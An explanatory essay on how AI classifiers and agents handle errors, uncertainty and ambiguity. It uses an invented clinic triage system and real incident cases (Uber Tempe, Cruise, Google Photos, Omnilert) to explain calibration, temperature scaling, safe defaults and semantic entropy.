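# Uncertain AI outputs and the limits of AI autonomy: how to design for both

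## Errors, uncertainty, ambiguity and autonomy

AI systems that sort, predict or write can produce wrong outputs, and it is often impossible to tell beforehand which ones will be wrong. Their designers have to decide what happens when an output is doubtful and how far the system may act without a person's approval. Approval matters more now that language models, which are trained to produce text, have become agents, which can use tools to send messages, change records or make bookings. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) warns that such an agent may act too early on an unclear request, and that the result can be expensive or hard to reverse.

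### From an input to a label

An invented clinic receives 1,000 messages a day from its patients, 50 of them urgent. An AI system labels each message urgent or routine, and it can also move or cancel appointments. The workload is realistic. *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* reports that patient messages to physicians rose 157% after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and that they range from medication refills to complicated accounts of symptoms. Researchers already test language models on this job. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) introduced a public set of 1,569 patient messages to test whether a model can pick the more urgent of two.

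The part of the clinic's system that does the labelling is a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. It turns the text of a message into numbers, combines them using weights that it learned in training, and ends up with a single number $z$. A standard formula then squeezes $z$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$z=0$ gives a score of 0.5, $z=2$ gives 0.88 and $z=-3.2$ gives 0.04. Training adjusts the weights until the scores for past messages are close to the labels that nurses gave them. The system uses a threshold to turn a score into a label. With a threshold of 0.5, every message scoring above 0.5 is labelled "urgent". The score can be read as a probability only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A language model repeats a similar operation many times,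 scoring every possible next piece of text, picking one, and starting again.

Suppose the classifier catches 45 of the 50 urgent messages and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 routine ones. The 5 urgent messages labelled routine are false negatives, and the 95 routine messages labelled urgent are false positives. The classifier gets 900 of the 1,000 messages right, but a program that labelled everything "routine" would get 950 right and miss every urgent patient.

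The cause is the base rate, the share of cases that belong to a category before anyone looks at the individual input. Here it is 5%. The low base rate also means that only 45 of the 140 flagged messages, about 32%, are urgent, even though the classifier correctly identifies 90% of both urgent and routine messages. On an emergency line where half the messages are urgent, 90% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Lowering the threshold would catch more urgent messages but also flag more routine ones, so the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

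### Four messages

An error count does not show why the system went wrong on a given message or what would have helped. Four messages from one morning illustrate this.

One patient writes, "Crushing pain in my chest since breakfast and my left arm has gone numb." The classifier scores this message 0.04 and files it as routine. The message is clear, and any nurse would have called the patient at once. This is a plain error, and nothing in the score indicated it. Confident errors are a familiar problem. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that an image classifier mistook for a typewriter keyboard and a stone wall, with 83% and 88% certainty. It also reproduces a film review that a text classifier correctly labelled negative. Changing one "this" to "that" made the classifier label the review positive.

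Another patient writes: "My monitor at home shows 185 over 122. It's an old machine and I feel fine." The patient needs a call the same day if the blood pressure reading is right, but the message can wait if the old machine reads high. One of these is the correct answer, but nobody knows which yet.

A third writes: "The scan found a small kidney stone. No pain at the moment. Can I wait for my appointment on the 20th?" The clinic already has the scan and the blood tests. Doctors can estimate how often similar stones cause trouble within a couple of weeks, but they can't tell whether this one will.

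A patient's last message reads, "I can't make Tuesday, please cancel," but the patient has two appointments that day, a blood test at nine and a cardiologist visit at three.

A practical way to tell such cases apart is to ask what would settle them.

| Message | More training data? | A better measurement? | A question to the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, scored 0.04 | Yes, with more examples like it | Not needed for the label | Not needed for the label |
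| 185 over 122 | No, it would only show how often old monitors read high | Yes | Only if the patient can measure again |
| Kidney stone | No, it would only sharpen the odds | No | No |
| "Please cancel" | No, it would only show what most patients mean | No | Yes |

No information available today can settle the kidney stone question. The classifier might well give that message and the blood pressure message the same score of 0.5, and the score alone wouldn't show that the blood pressure message is worth a phone call to arrange a new reading. Error differs from uncertainty, which describes what someone knows before the truth comes out. An output is an error if it doesn't match the truth, so a system can be certain and wrong, or very unsure and right.

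The system is uncertain about the blood pressure reading because it lacks the means to find the one correct label. The cancellation request is ambiguous. It has two reasonable interpretations, and no action is correct until somebody chooses between them. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, illustrate ambiguity with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one.

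They distinguish the ambiguity in a question from the part of it that a given model can detect, because a model whose training covered only one of the films cannot give a second reading. In their tests, larger models found more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of finding them all. The clinic's system has the same problem if it can access only the cardiologist's calendar. It will find one appointment on Tuesday and cancel it without detecting that the request could have meant another.

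Ambiguous questions do not necessarily get low confidence scores. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models and 16 methods of scoring uncertainty on 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single correct answer, one with several correct answers, any of which was acceptable, and one missing a detail needed to answer it. The models almost never asked for the missing detail. They picked one reading and stuck to it, so their uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on questions they simply got wrong.

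Questions with several good answers produced the reverse problem. A model asked to name a desert animal spreads its probability over many animals. If $N$ answers are equally good, each gets a probability of only $1/N$, which the scoring method counts as doubt even though any of them would do. The models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and none was a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), so the exact size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The failure to ask for clarification does not seem to come simply from an inability to spot ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but seldom request clarification when just given the questions.

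### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers mostly classify uncertainty using two older terms, epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains however much one learns. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili has a fifty-fifty chance of guessing either correctly, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while they have no way to learn the result of the toss in advance. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the terms to two notions of probability, one as the stable frequency of an event and the other as a degree of belief.

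A single probability cannot tell the two apart, so the usual formula compares many models that all fit the training data. Write $x$ for the message, $y$ for the label, $\theta$ for the weights of one such model, and $H$ for entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is (0 for a certainty, 1 for a fair coin). Then

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

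The aleatoric term is the average uncertainty of the individual models' predictions, and the epistemic term is how much those predictions differ. Suppose two models are equally plausible. If both give the kidney stone message a probability of 0.5, each has 1 bit of uncertainty and their predictions don't differ, so the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. Now suppose a message mentions a drug that hardly appears in the training data, and one model gives it a probability of 0 while the other gives it 1. The average is again 0.5 and the total again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic because it comes from the difference between the predictions.

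This works less well for language models. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that a deployed language model is a single set of weights. There is no second set whose predictions could differ, so the epistemic term drops to zero and the formula attributes even uncertainty from missing knowledge to chance.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how the problem is defined, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress. Two categories that overlap when a classifier uses one feature of each case may separate cleanly when it uses a second as well. In the blood pressure message, the doubt caused by the old monitor's error is aleatoric for a classifier that has only the text, because no amount of training removes it, but epistemic for a clinic that can take another reading.

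*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the formula and the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as doubt that shrinks with more training data. Suppose all the clinic's training messages concern adults, and a parent writes about a baby. If what makes a baby's case urgent has no bearing on adults, another million adult messages will not help, while a few about babies might resolve the doubt. This doubt is epistemic under the formula but not under the common definition, at least if new data come from the same source as the old. Young proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere removes. The proof relies on a case in which the old data carry no information about the new question. With a little overlap the doubt does shrink,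 but the number of examples needed rises steeply as the overlap gets smaller.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty breaks down for language-model agents in conversation. One reason they give is that researchers define the terms differently. Suppose a learner has narrowed its options to two models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the models, but close to its minimum if defined by how many models remain. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), who compared a wide range of methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates.

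Their argument about conversation matters most for an agent, and "please cancel" illustrates it well. Taken on its own, the message fits both appointments and no better model could choose between them, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the system can ask which appointment the patient means, and one reply removes the uncertainty, so it is epistemic. If the system decides to ask nothing more, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric again until the system comes up with another question. Kirchhof and colleagues adopt the conclusion Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen reached for engineering in 2009, that the label only indicates which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

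Kirchhof and colleagues propose replacing the division with research on three stages of an interaction. The first is underspecification, where the user has left out information or has not made the task clear. Min and colleagues (2020) found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a well-known collection of Google queries. More training cannot resolve them, because only the user has the missing information. The second stage is interactive learning, where the agent asks follow-up questions to solve the case at hand without pestering the user. In the third, the agent should express any remaining doubt in words, stating the possible answers, why it cannot choose between them and what would help. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the old terms remain useful when developers choose which new training examples to collect, and that a plain number is still better than an explanation when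 the recipient is another program.

The criticism of the definitions seems right. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) also concludes that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. It proposes starting from the decision and measuring uncertainty as the loss one still expects after taking the best available action. On that measure, two clinics with identical scores can face different amounts of uncertainty, because a missed emergency does more harm at one of them.

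Lin and colleagues still use the terms, however, because different kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. An unclear request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for a search or a handover to someone else. Yet they classify the unclear request as aleatoric, which is supposed to be irreducible, even though the question they recommend would remove the uncertainty. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) also counts ambiguous input as aleatoric, while Goloburda and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate source of uncertainty because clarification can reduce it. Designers can work out what would resolve an uncertainty, and whether the system can get it in time, without first settling how to classify it.

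Agents face more sources of uncertainty than classifiers do. Lin and colleagues add unreliable tools, early mistakes that carry over into later steps, and claims that one agent accepts from another without any indication of how uncertain they are. For instance, the clinic's calendar might return yesterday's bookings, an error the agent couldn't detect by reading the patient's message more carefully. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift in how researchers use uncertainty, from a score attached to a finished answer to a signal that determines whether an agent goes ahead, looks something up, asks or declines.

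Autonomy concerns who makes the decision. In assisted intelligence the person decides, in augmented intelligence the person and the system decide together, and in autonomous intelligence the system decides. How much autonomy a system can have depends on how it handles uncertainty. For example, a clinic can let a system act alone on clear cases only if the system reliably identifies the unclear ones and either asks about them or passes them to a person.

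## What a system should do when it misclassifies

A system can ask a question or pass the case to a person when its confidence is low. The clinic's classifier was confident when it scored a message from a patient with crushing chest pain at 0.04. Checks that rely on the system's confidence miss errors like this, so engineers also have to limit the harm a wrong label does once the system acts on it.

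It makes sense to start by ranking errors by their consequences, which an error count leaves out. At the clinic, a routine message flagged as urgent wastes a minute or two of a nurse's time. An urgent message filed as routine could lead to a patient's death, because nobody will look at it until its turn in the routine queue. Cancelling the wrong appointment falls between the two. It does little harm if the patient notices within the hour, but much more once the clinic has given the cardiologist's slot to someone else.

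The ranking has to account for each error's eventual consequences. A "routine" label that only sorts a queue is far less dangerous than one that triggers an automatic reply telling the patient not to come in, even if both are wrong equally often. These differences in harm can help set the threshold for acting, and they also show where a second check is worth having. The clinic could send every message that mentions chest pain to a nurse, whatever its score. This crude rule would flag many messages about old muscle strains, but it would have caught the one the classifier missed.

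### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software labelled the woman in the last few seconds before the crash.

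| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
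| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected her in plenty of time but never labelled her a pedestrian. The wrong labels were so harmful because the software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again as if the object had just appeared.

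Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software assigned a goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian from one moment to the next.

The woman's earlier positions would have shown her moving across the road, however the software classified her. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. The clinic's system could fail in a similar way. If a patient writes three times in an hour, sounding a little worse each time, a classifier that scores each message separately may put all three just below the threshold.

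A more general protection is to keep several hypotheses alive instead of committing to the likeliest label. The chance that an object will enter the car's lane is then an average over the possible labels, weighted by how probable each one is:

$$P(\text{enters lane}) = \sum_k P(\text{label } k)\; P(\text{enters lane} \mid \text{label } k,\ \text{past positions})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an object has a 40% chance of being a vehicle, 35% of being a bicycle and 25% of being a pedestrian. Given its movement so far, a vehicle would enter the lane 5% of the time, a bicycle 20% and a pedestrian 80%. Software that settles on "vehicle" will plan for a 5% risk. The average risk, weighted by the probability of each label, is $0.02 + 0.07 + 0.20 = 0.29$, or 29%, nearly six times as high. Labels that keep changing, as they did in Tempe, are a sign that no single label deserves much confidence.

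However, a car that accounts for unlikely hypotheses will brake unnecessarily more often. Uber also worried about false alarms, and its attempt to prevent them made the crash worse.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it had time to check whether the hazard was real and the operator had time to take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

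It ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when another rule took effect. If the permitted braking couldn't prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to lessen the impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

A rough calculation shows how much these rules mattered. At 1.2 seconds the car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The distance needed to stop at a constant deceleration $a$ is

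$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ metres}$$

so the permitted braking couldn't have prevented the crash. The limit on build-up was even more restrictive. At 5 m/s³ the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the car had left.

Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash. Under those rules, ignoring any mechanical delay, the car would have hit the woman at about 23 mph instead of 39. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms did not increase after it removed the pause, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

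The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could have served as a second check. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real benefit might have been smaller.

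With both kinds of hard braking unavailable, avoiding the crash depended on the operator. She was looking down towards her phone from about six seconds before impact until one second before, and started steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for poor oversight and for not guarding against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The previous autumn, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

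The operator was also a poor safeguard against misclassification because the tablet beside her would not have revealed that the labels kept changing. It showed the route and the car's movement, so even a careful operator would have had to spot the danger without the system's help. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had mislabelled something.

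### When a safe default causes harm

Engineers need to do more than pick a cautious default, which is the action a system takes when it has no better option. Earlier braking would have helped in Tempe, but a cautious default was not enough in a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph. In an analysis that Cruise commissioned and released (Cruise, 2024), the engineering firm Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided the second impact either. But the car then stopped for less than a tenth of a second and moved off again. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

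The car moved because its software had misread the collision. The software was supposed to make an emergency stop after a serious impact and pull over to the outermost lane, out of traffic, after a less serious one. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the relevant sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car rather than in front of it, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

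The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car's systems had further evidence that something was wrong, since a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time and the traction control reacted as her body resisted the car's movement. The car finally stopped because the software treated a mismatch between the rotation of its wheels as a malfunction. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

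The software's label for the woman had also become intermittent soon after the Nissan hit her, but this time that didn't affect what the car did after its own collision with her. Cruise's collision software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable person, even if it had no label. That is a good default, and much better than Uber's assumption that an unknown object would stay put, but it didn't protect against a wrong location.

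Pulling over makes sense after a side scrape but is terrible when a person is under the car. Uber's defaults also suited the situations their designers had in mind. An unknown object is often standing still, and a one-second pause is harmless if the alarm is false. A default is safe only if the system has read the situation correctly, and the error that makes the default necessary may also have made the system misread the situation.

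Engineers should check a default action against every interpretation the evidence allows, including unlikely ones. If a car has hit a person and can't reliably locate them, it could crush them by moving or be hit from behind if it stays put. Staying put is clearly better in most places, though not on a railway crossing. The software should also recheck its interpretation before each further action. Exponent noted that an attentive driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

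The clinic has a milder version of this problem. Sending doubtful messages to a nurse is a safe default while the clinic is open, but at night, when nobody will read them until the next day, it could leave an emergency unanswered. After hours, the system should also send the patient an emergency number immediately.

### Removing a category

Engineers can also prevent a particular error by removing the label. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. According to a *New York Times* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Google stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem.

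The newspaper tested the app eight years later, and the app still couldn't find gorillas. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that searches for baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys also failed. Apple's photo app behaved similarly, returning results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape.

Removing the label was quick and certain to work, because an app can't misuse a label it never applies. It also fits the ranking of errors by consequence, since the original mistake was a racist insult and failing to find a photo from the zoo is a nuisance. But the app now misses every real gorilla, and the classifier may be no more accurate than before. Removing the label also made fixing the classifier much less urgent.

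It is unclear whether the block still exists. The Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated exhibit page, says the block was still in place nearly a decade later. Google has since introduced a search based on its Gemini models, and Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that users will be able to switch back to the classic version. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the newer search finds gorillas. Google says that nearly half a billion people search their photos every month, so even a minor gap affects many of them.

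This approach suits a photo album, where an unlabelled picture does no harm, but not a self-driving car, which has to avoid people whether or not its software has a category for them. Uber's software effectively had no category for a pedestrian who meant to cross away from a crosswalk. The clinic could have a receptionist cancel appointments instead of its system, though service would be slower. It couldn't remove the label "urgent" without defeating the purpose of the system.

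### Making corrections stick

If an error gets through, someone has to be able to correct it, and the correction has to reach everyone who might act on the error. This failed on 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Maryland, where Omnilert's gun-detection software mistook a student's bag of crisps for a firearm.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the district's safety staff and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Officers with guns drawn surrounded a group of students, detained four teenagers and searched at least one of them, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*.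 CBS places the cancellation after the search, which conflicts with the district's timeline and the findings of the state's inspector general for education.

The inspector general found that the principal opened the alert from a text message and watched the video. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal noticed the cancellation only after police told her the school grounds were clear. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of texts, and that the district review how many people receive alerts. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* adds that the district loses control of the notifications once police become involved.

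In a statement printed in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, Omnilert defends sending anything that might be a gun for human review, arguing that missing a real one is the worst possible outcome. It also says that a cancelled alert has to stay cancelled. Treating a missed gun as worse than a false alarm is reasonable, but it makes cancellations the system's most common result. More than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives, according to the inspector general's figure in the students' lawsuit, described in WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The cancellation process therefore needs to be at least as reliable as the alert.

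According to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the lawsuit also alleges that this alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. No court has yet ruled on the students' claims. If the figure is right, it could easily have led people to trust the original alert more than they should have.

A separate cancellation message is easy to miss. It would be safer to change the alert itself, so that anyone who opens the old link sees that staff have cancelled it and has to give a reason before calling the police. Similarly, when the clinic's agent cancels the wrong appointment, restoring the calendar entry is not enough if the agent has already texted the patient and offered the slot to someone else. The agent should keep a record of everyone it has notified, so that one correction reaches them all.

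### Learning from corrections

People can correct only the errors they see, so retraining a classifier on their corrections can bias it. Each day the clinic's nurses read the 140 messages flagged as urgent and move 95 of them to the routine queue. The 5 urgent messages that the classifier missed are hard to spot among the 860 it labelled routine. A developer who retrains the classifier only on the nurses' corrections will give it 95 examples a day of messages that were less urgent than it predicted, and almost none of messages that were more urgent. The new version will probably flag fewer messages. Nurses will then make fewer corrections, which will look like an improvement even if the classifier is missing more emergencies.

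To find the missed emergencies, somebody has to read messages that nobody had reason to doubt. Suppose a nurse checks a random 5% of the messages labelled routine, which is 43 a day. Over 20 working days she reads 860 messages and should find about 5 urgent ones. Each represents $1/0.05 = 20$ urgent messages, so the estimate is 100 missed emergencies over the period, or 5 a day. The estimate is rough, because chance could easily make the count 3 or 7 instead of 5, but without the sample the clinic would have no estimate. Giving each of these examples a weight of 20 in training keeps the far more numerous false alarms from dominating.

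The nurse should read these messages without seeing the classifier's label, since people tend to go along with suggestions. She should also record why she changes a label. If she moves a chest pain message out of the urgent queue because the patient has already called an ambulance, the original label was right, and a classifier trained on her change would learn to treat chest pain as less urgent. Outcomes can mislead too, because an urgent message may look like a false alarm in the records if the patient recovered after prompt treatment.

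Sometimes the right response is to change the design rather than add training examples. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Its operators told the NTSB that they encountered jaywalking pedestrians, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for this, but Uber had not designed its software to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks. It added this after the crash, and in the company's own simulation the revised software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

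## How a system measures its own uncertainty

The clinic can send doubtful messages to a nurse only if its system's scores separate them from the clear ones. The chest pain message scored 0.04, which means the classifier was 96% confident that it was routine. This one mistake doesn't prove that the classifier is overconfident, since a system that is 96% confident should still be wrong 4 times in 100. To find out whether the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, the clinic has to compare many scores with the true labels.

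### Calibration

A system is calibrated if, among all the outputs it gives with confidence $p$, a share $p$ are correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Confidence here is the probability of the label the system chose. Few outputs have exactly the same confidence, so the usual test sorts them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct outputs. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

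$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

There are $n$ outputs in $M$ bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose the clinic tests 200 messages. The classifier gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.9 and labels 75 of those correctly. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6 and labels 60 correctly. Then

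$$\text{ECE} = \frac{100}{200}\,|0.75-0.90| + \frac{100}{200}\,|0.60-0.60| = 0.075$$

The confidence is off by 7.5 percentage points on average. All of the error comes from the half of the messages where the system is more confident, which are the ones the clinic would be most inclined to let it handle alone. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a stricter measure for high-risk uses, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which is 15 percentage points here.

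Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become less calibrated as they became more accurate. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.85% for a small network of an older design and 16.53% for a more accurate network with 110 layers. Their explanation is that once a large network labels almost every training example correctly, training can still improve its score on those examples by pushing its confidence closer to 100%. In one of their training runs, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse.

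Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's number $z$ by a constant $T$, the temperature, before turning it into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. Developers choose $T$ by trying values on labelled messages that the classifier did not train on. In the clinic's test, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to $z \approx 2.2$. Dividing by $T=2$ gives 1.1, which lowers the confidence to 0.75 and matches the accuracy on those messages. But the same temperature lowers 0.6 to 0.55 on messages where the confidence already matched the accuracy, so the ECE falls from 0.075 to 0.025 rather than to zero.

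Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. A method with thousands of adjustable numbers fitted the held-out examples too closely and raised the error to 25.49%.

However, temperature scaling can't change which label is more likely, or the order of the scores. The chest pain message had $z=-3.2$. Dividing $z$ by 2 raises its score from 0.04 to 0.17, but the classifier still labels it routine and ranks it below every message that scored higher before.

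Good calibration alone doesn't make confidence scores useful. A program that gave every message a 5% chance of being urgent would be perfectly calibrated at a clinic where 5% of messages are urgent, but nurses couldn't use its scores to decide which messages to read first. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks outputs, usually with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A system that is overconfident everywhere can still have a high AUROC. Rescaling its scores can correct the overconfidence fairly easily, but rescaling can't fix a bad ranking.

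Calibration can also fail when the inputs change. Guo and colleagues assume that the training data, the held-out data and the new cases all come from the same source. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both deteriorated when this assumption no longer held.

The clinic could run into this without a single patient writing differently. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated in summer, when 5% of messages are urgent, and a winter flu outbreak doubles the share to 10%. By Bayes' rule, the odds behind every score are now higher by a factor of

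$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.05/0.95} \approx 2.1$$

A message that scores 0.5 now has a 68% chance of being urgent, and one that scores 0.1 has a 19% chance. The classifier still scores messages as it did in the summer, because their text is its only input. Only a fresh sample of labelled messages would reveal the problem.

### Confidence in a language model's answers

The clinic's agent also answers patients' questions, and there it chooses among endless possible sentences instead of two labels. The cheapest estimate of its confidence uses probabilities that the model computes anyway, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of ten tokens gets 0.35 and one of twenty gets 0.12, so long answers look doubtful just because they are long. Researchers often correct for length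 $L$ with a geometric mean, which gives 0.9 in both cases:

$$\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\Big)^{1/L}$$

A bigger problem than length is that token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording, which usually doesn't matter. A model might be sure that the capital of France is Paris and still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also points out that developers who rent a model through a company's interface typically don't get the probabilities.

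Anyone can ask a model how confident it is. A developer can request a percentage, or show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True". Lin and colleagues describe mixed evidence on such self-assessments. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but later training on human preferences could make them overconfident.

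*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known form of semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty that doesn't count differences in wording as disagreement. The system asks the model the same question several times, groups answers that have the same meaning, and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.

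Suppose a patient asks how long to go without food before a blood test at nine in the morning, and the developer samples ten answers. Five of them mean twelve hours, including one that tells the patient not to eat after nine the evening before. Three mean eight hours, and two say that fasting is unnecessary. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

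A nat is the unit used with the natural logarithm, and 1.03 nats equal 1.49 bits. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0 nats, and ten with ten different meanings would give 2.30. A method that compared only the wording would also give 2.30 here if all ten sentences were worded differently, even though half of them have the same meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for the probability of the "True" token. To adapt the method to longer texts, they split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether new answers agreed with the claim.

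The method can group answers wrongly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. It can also miss uncertainty about an agent's actions because, as Lin and colleagues note, two actions can have different consequences even when their descriptions match. Ten sampled replies might all say "I've cancelled your Tuesday appointment", even though the agent cancelled the blood test in six of them and the cardiologist appointment in four.

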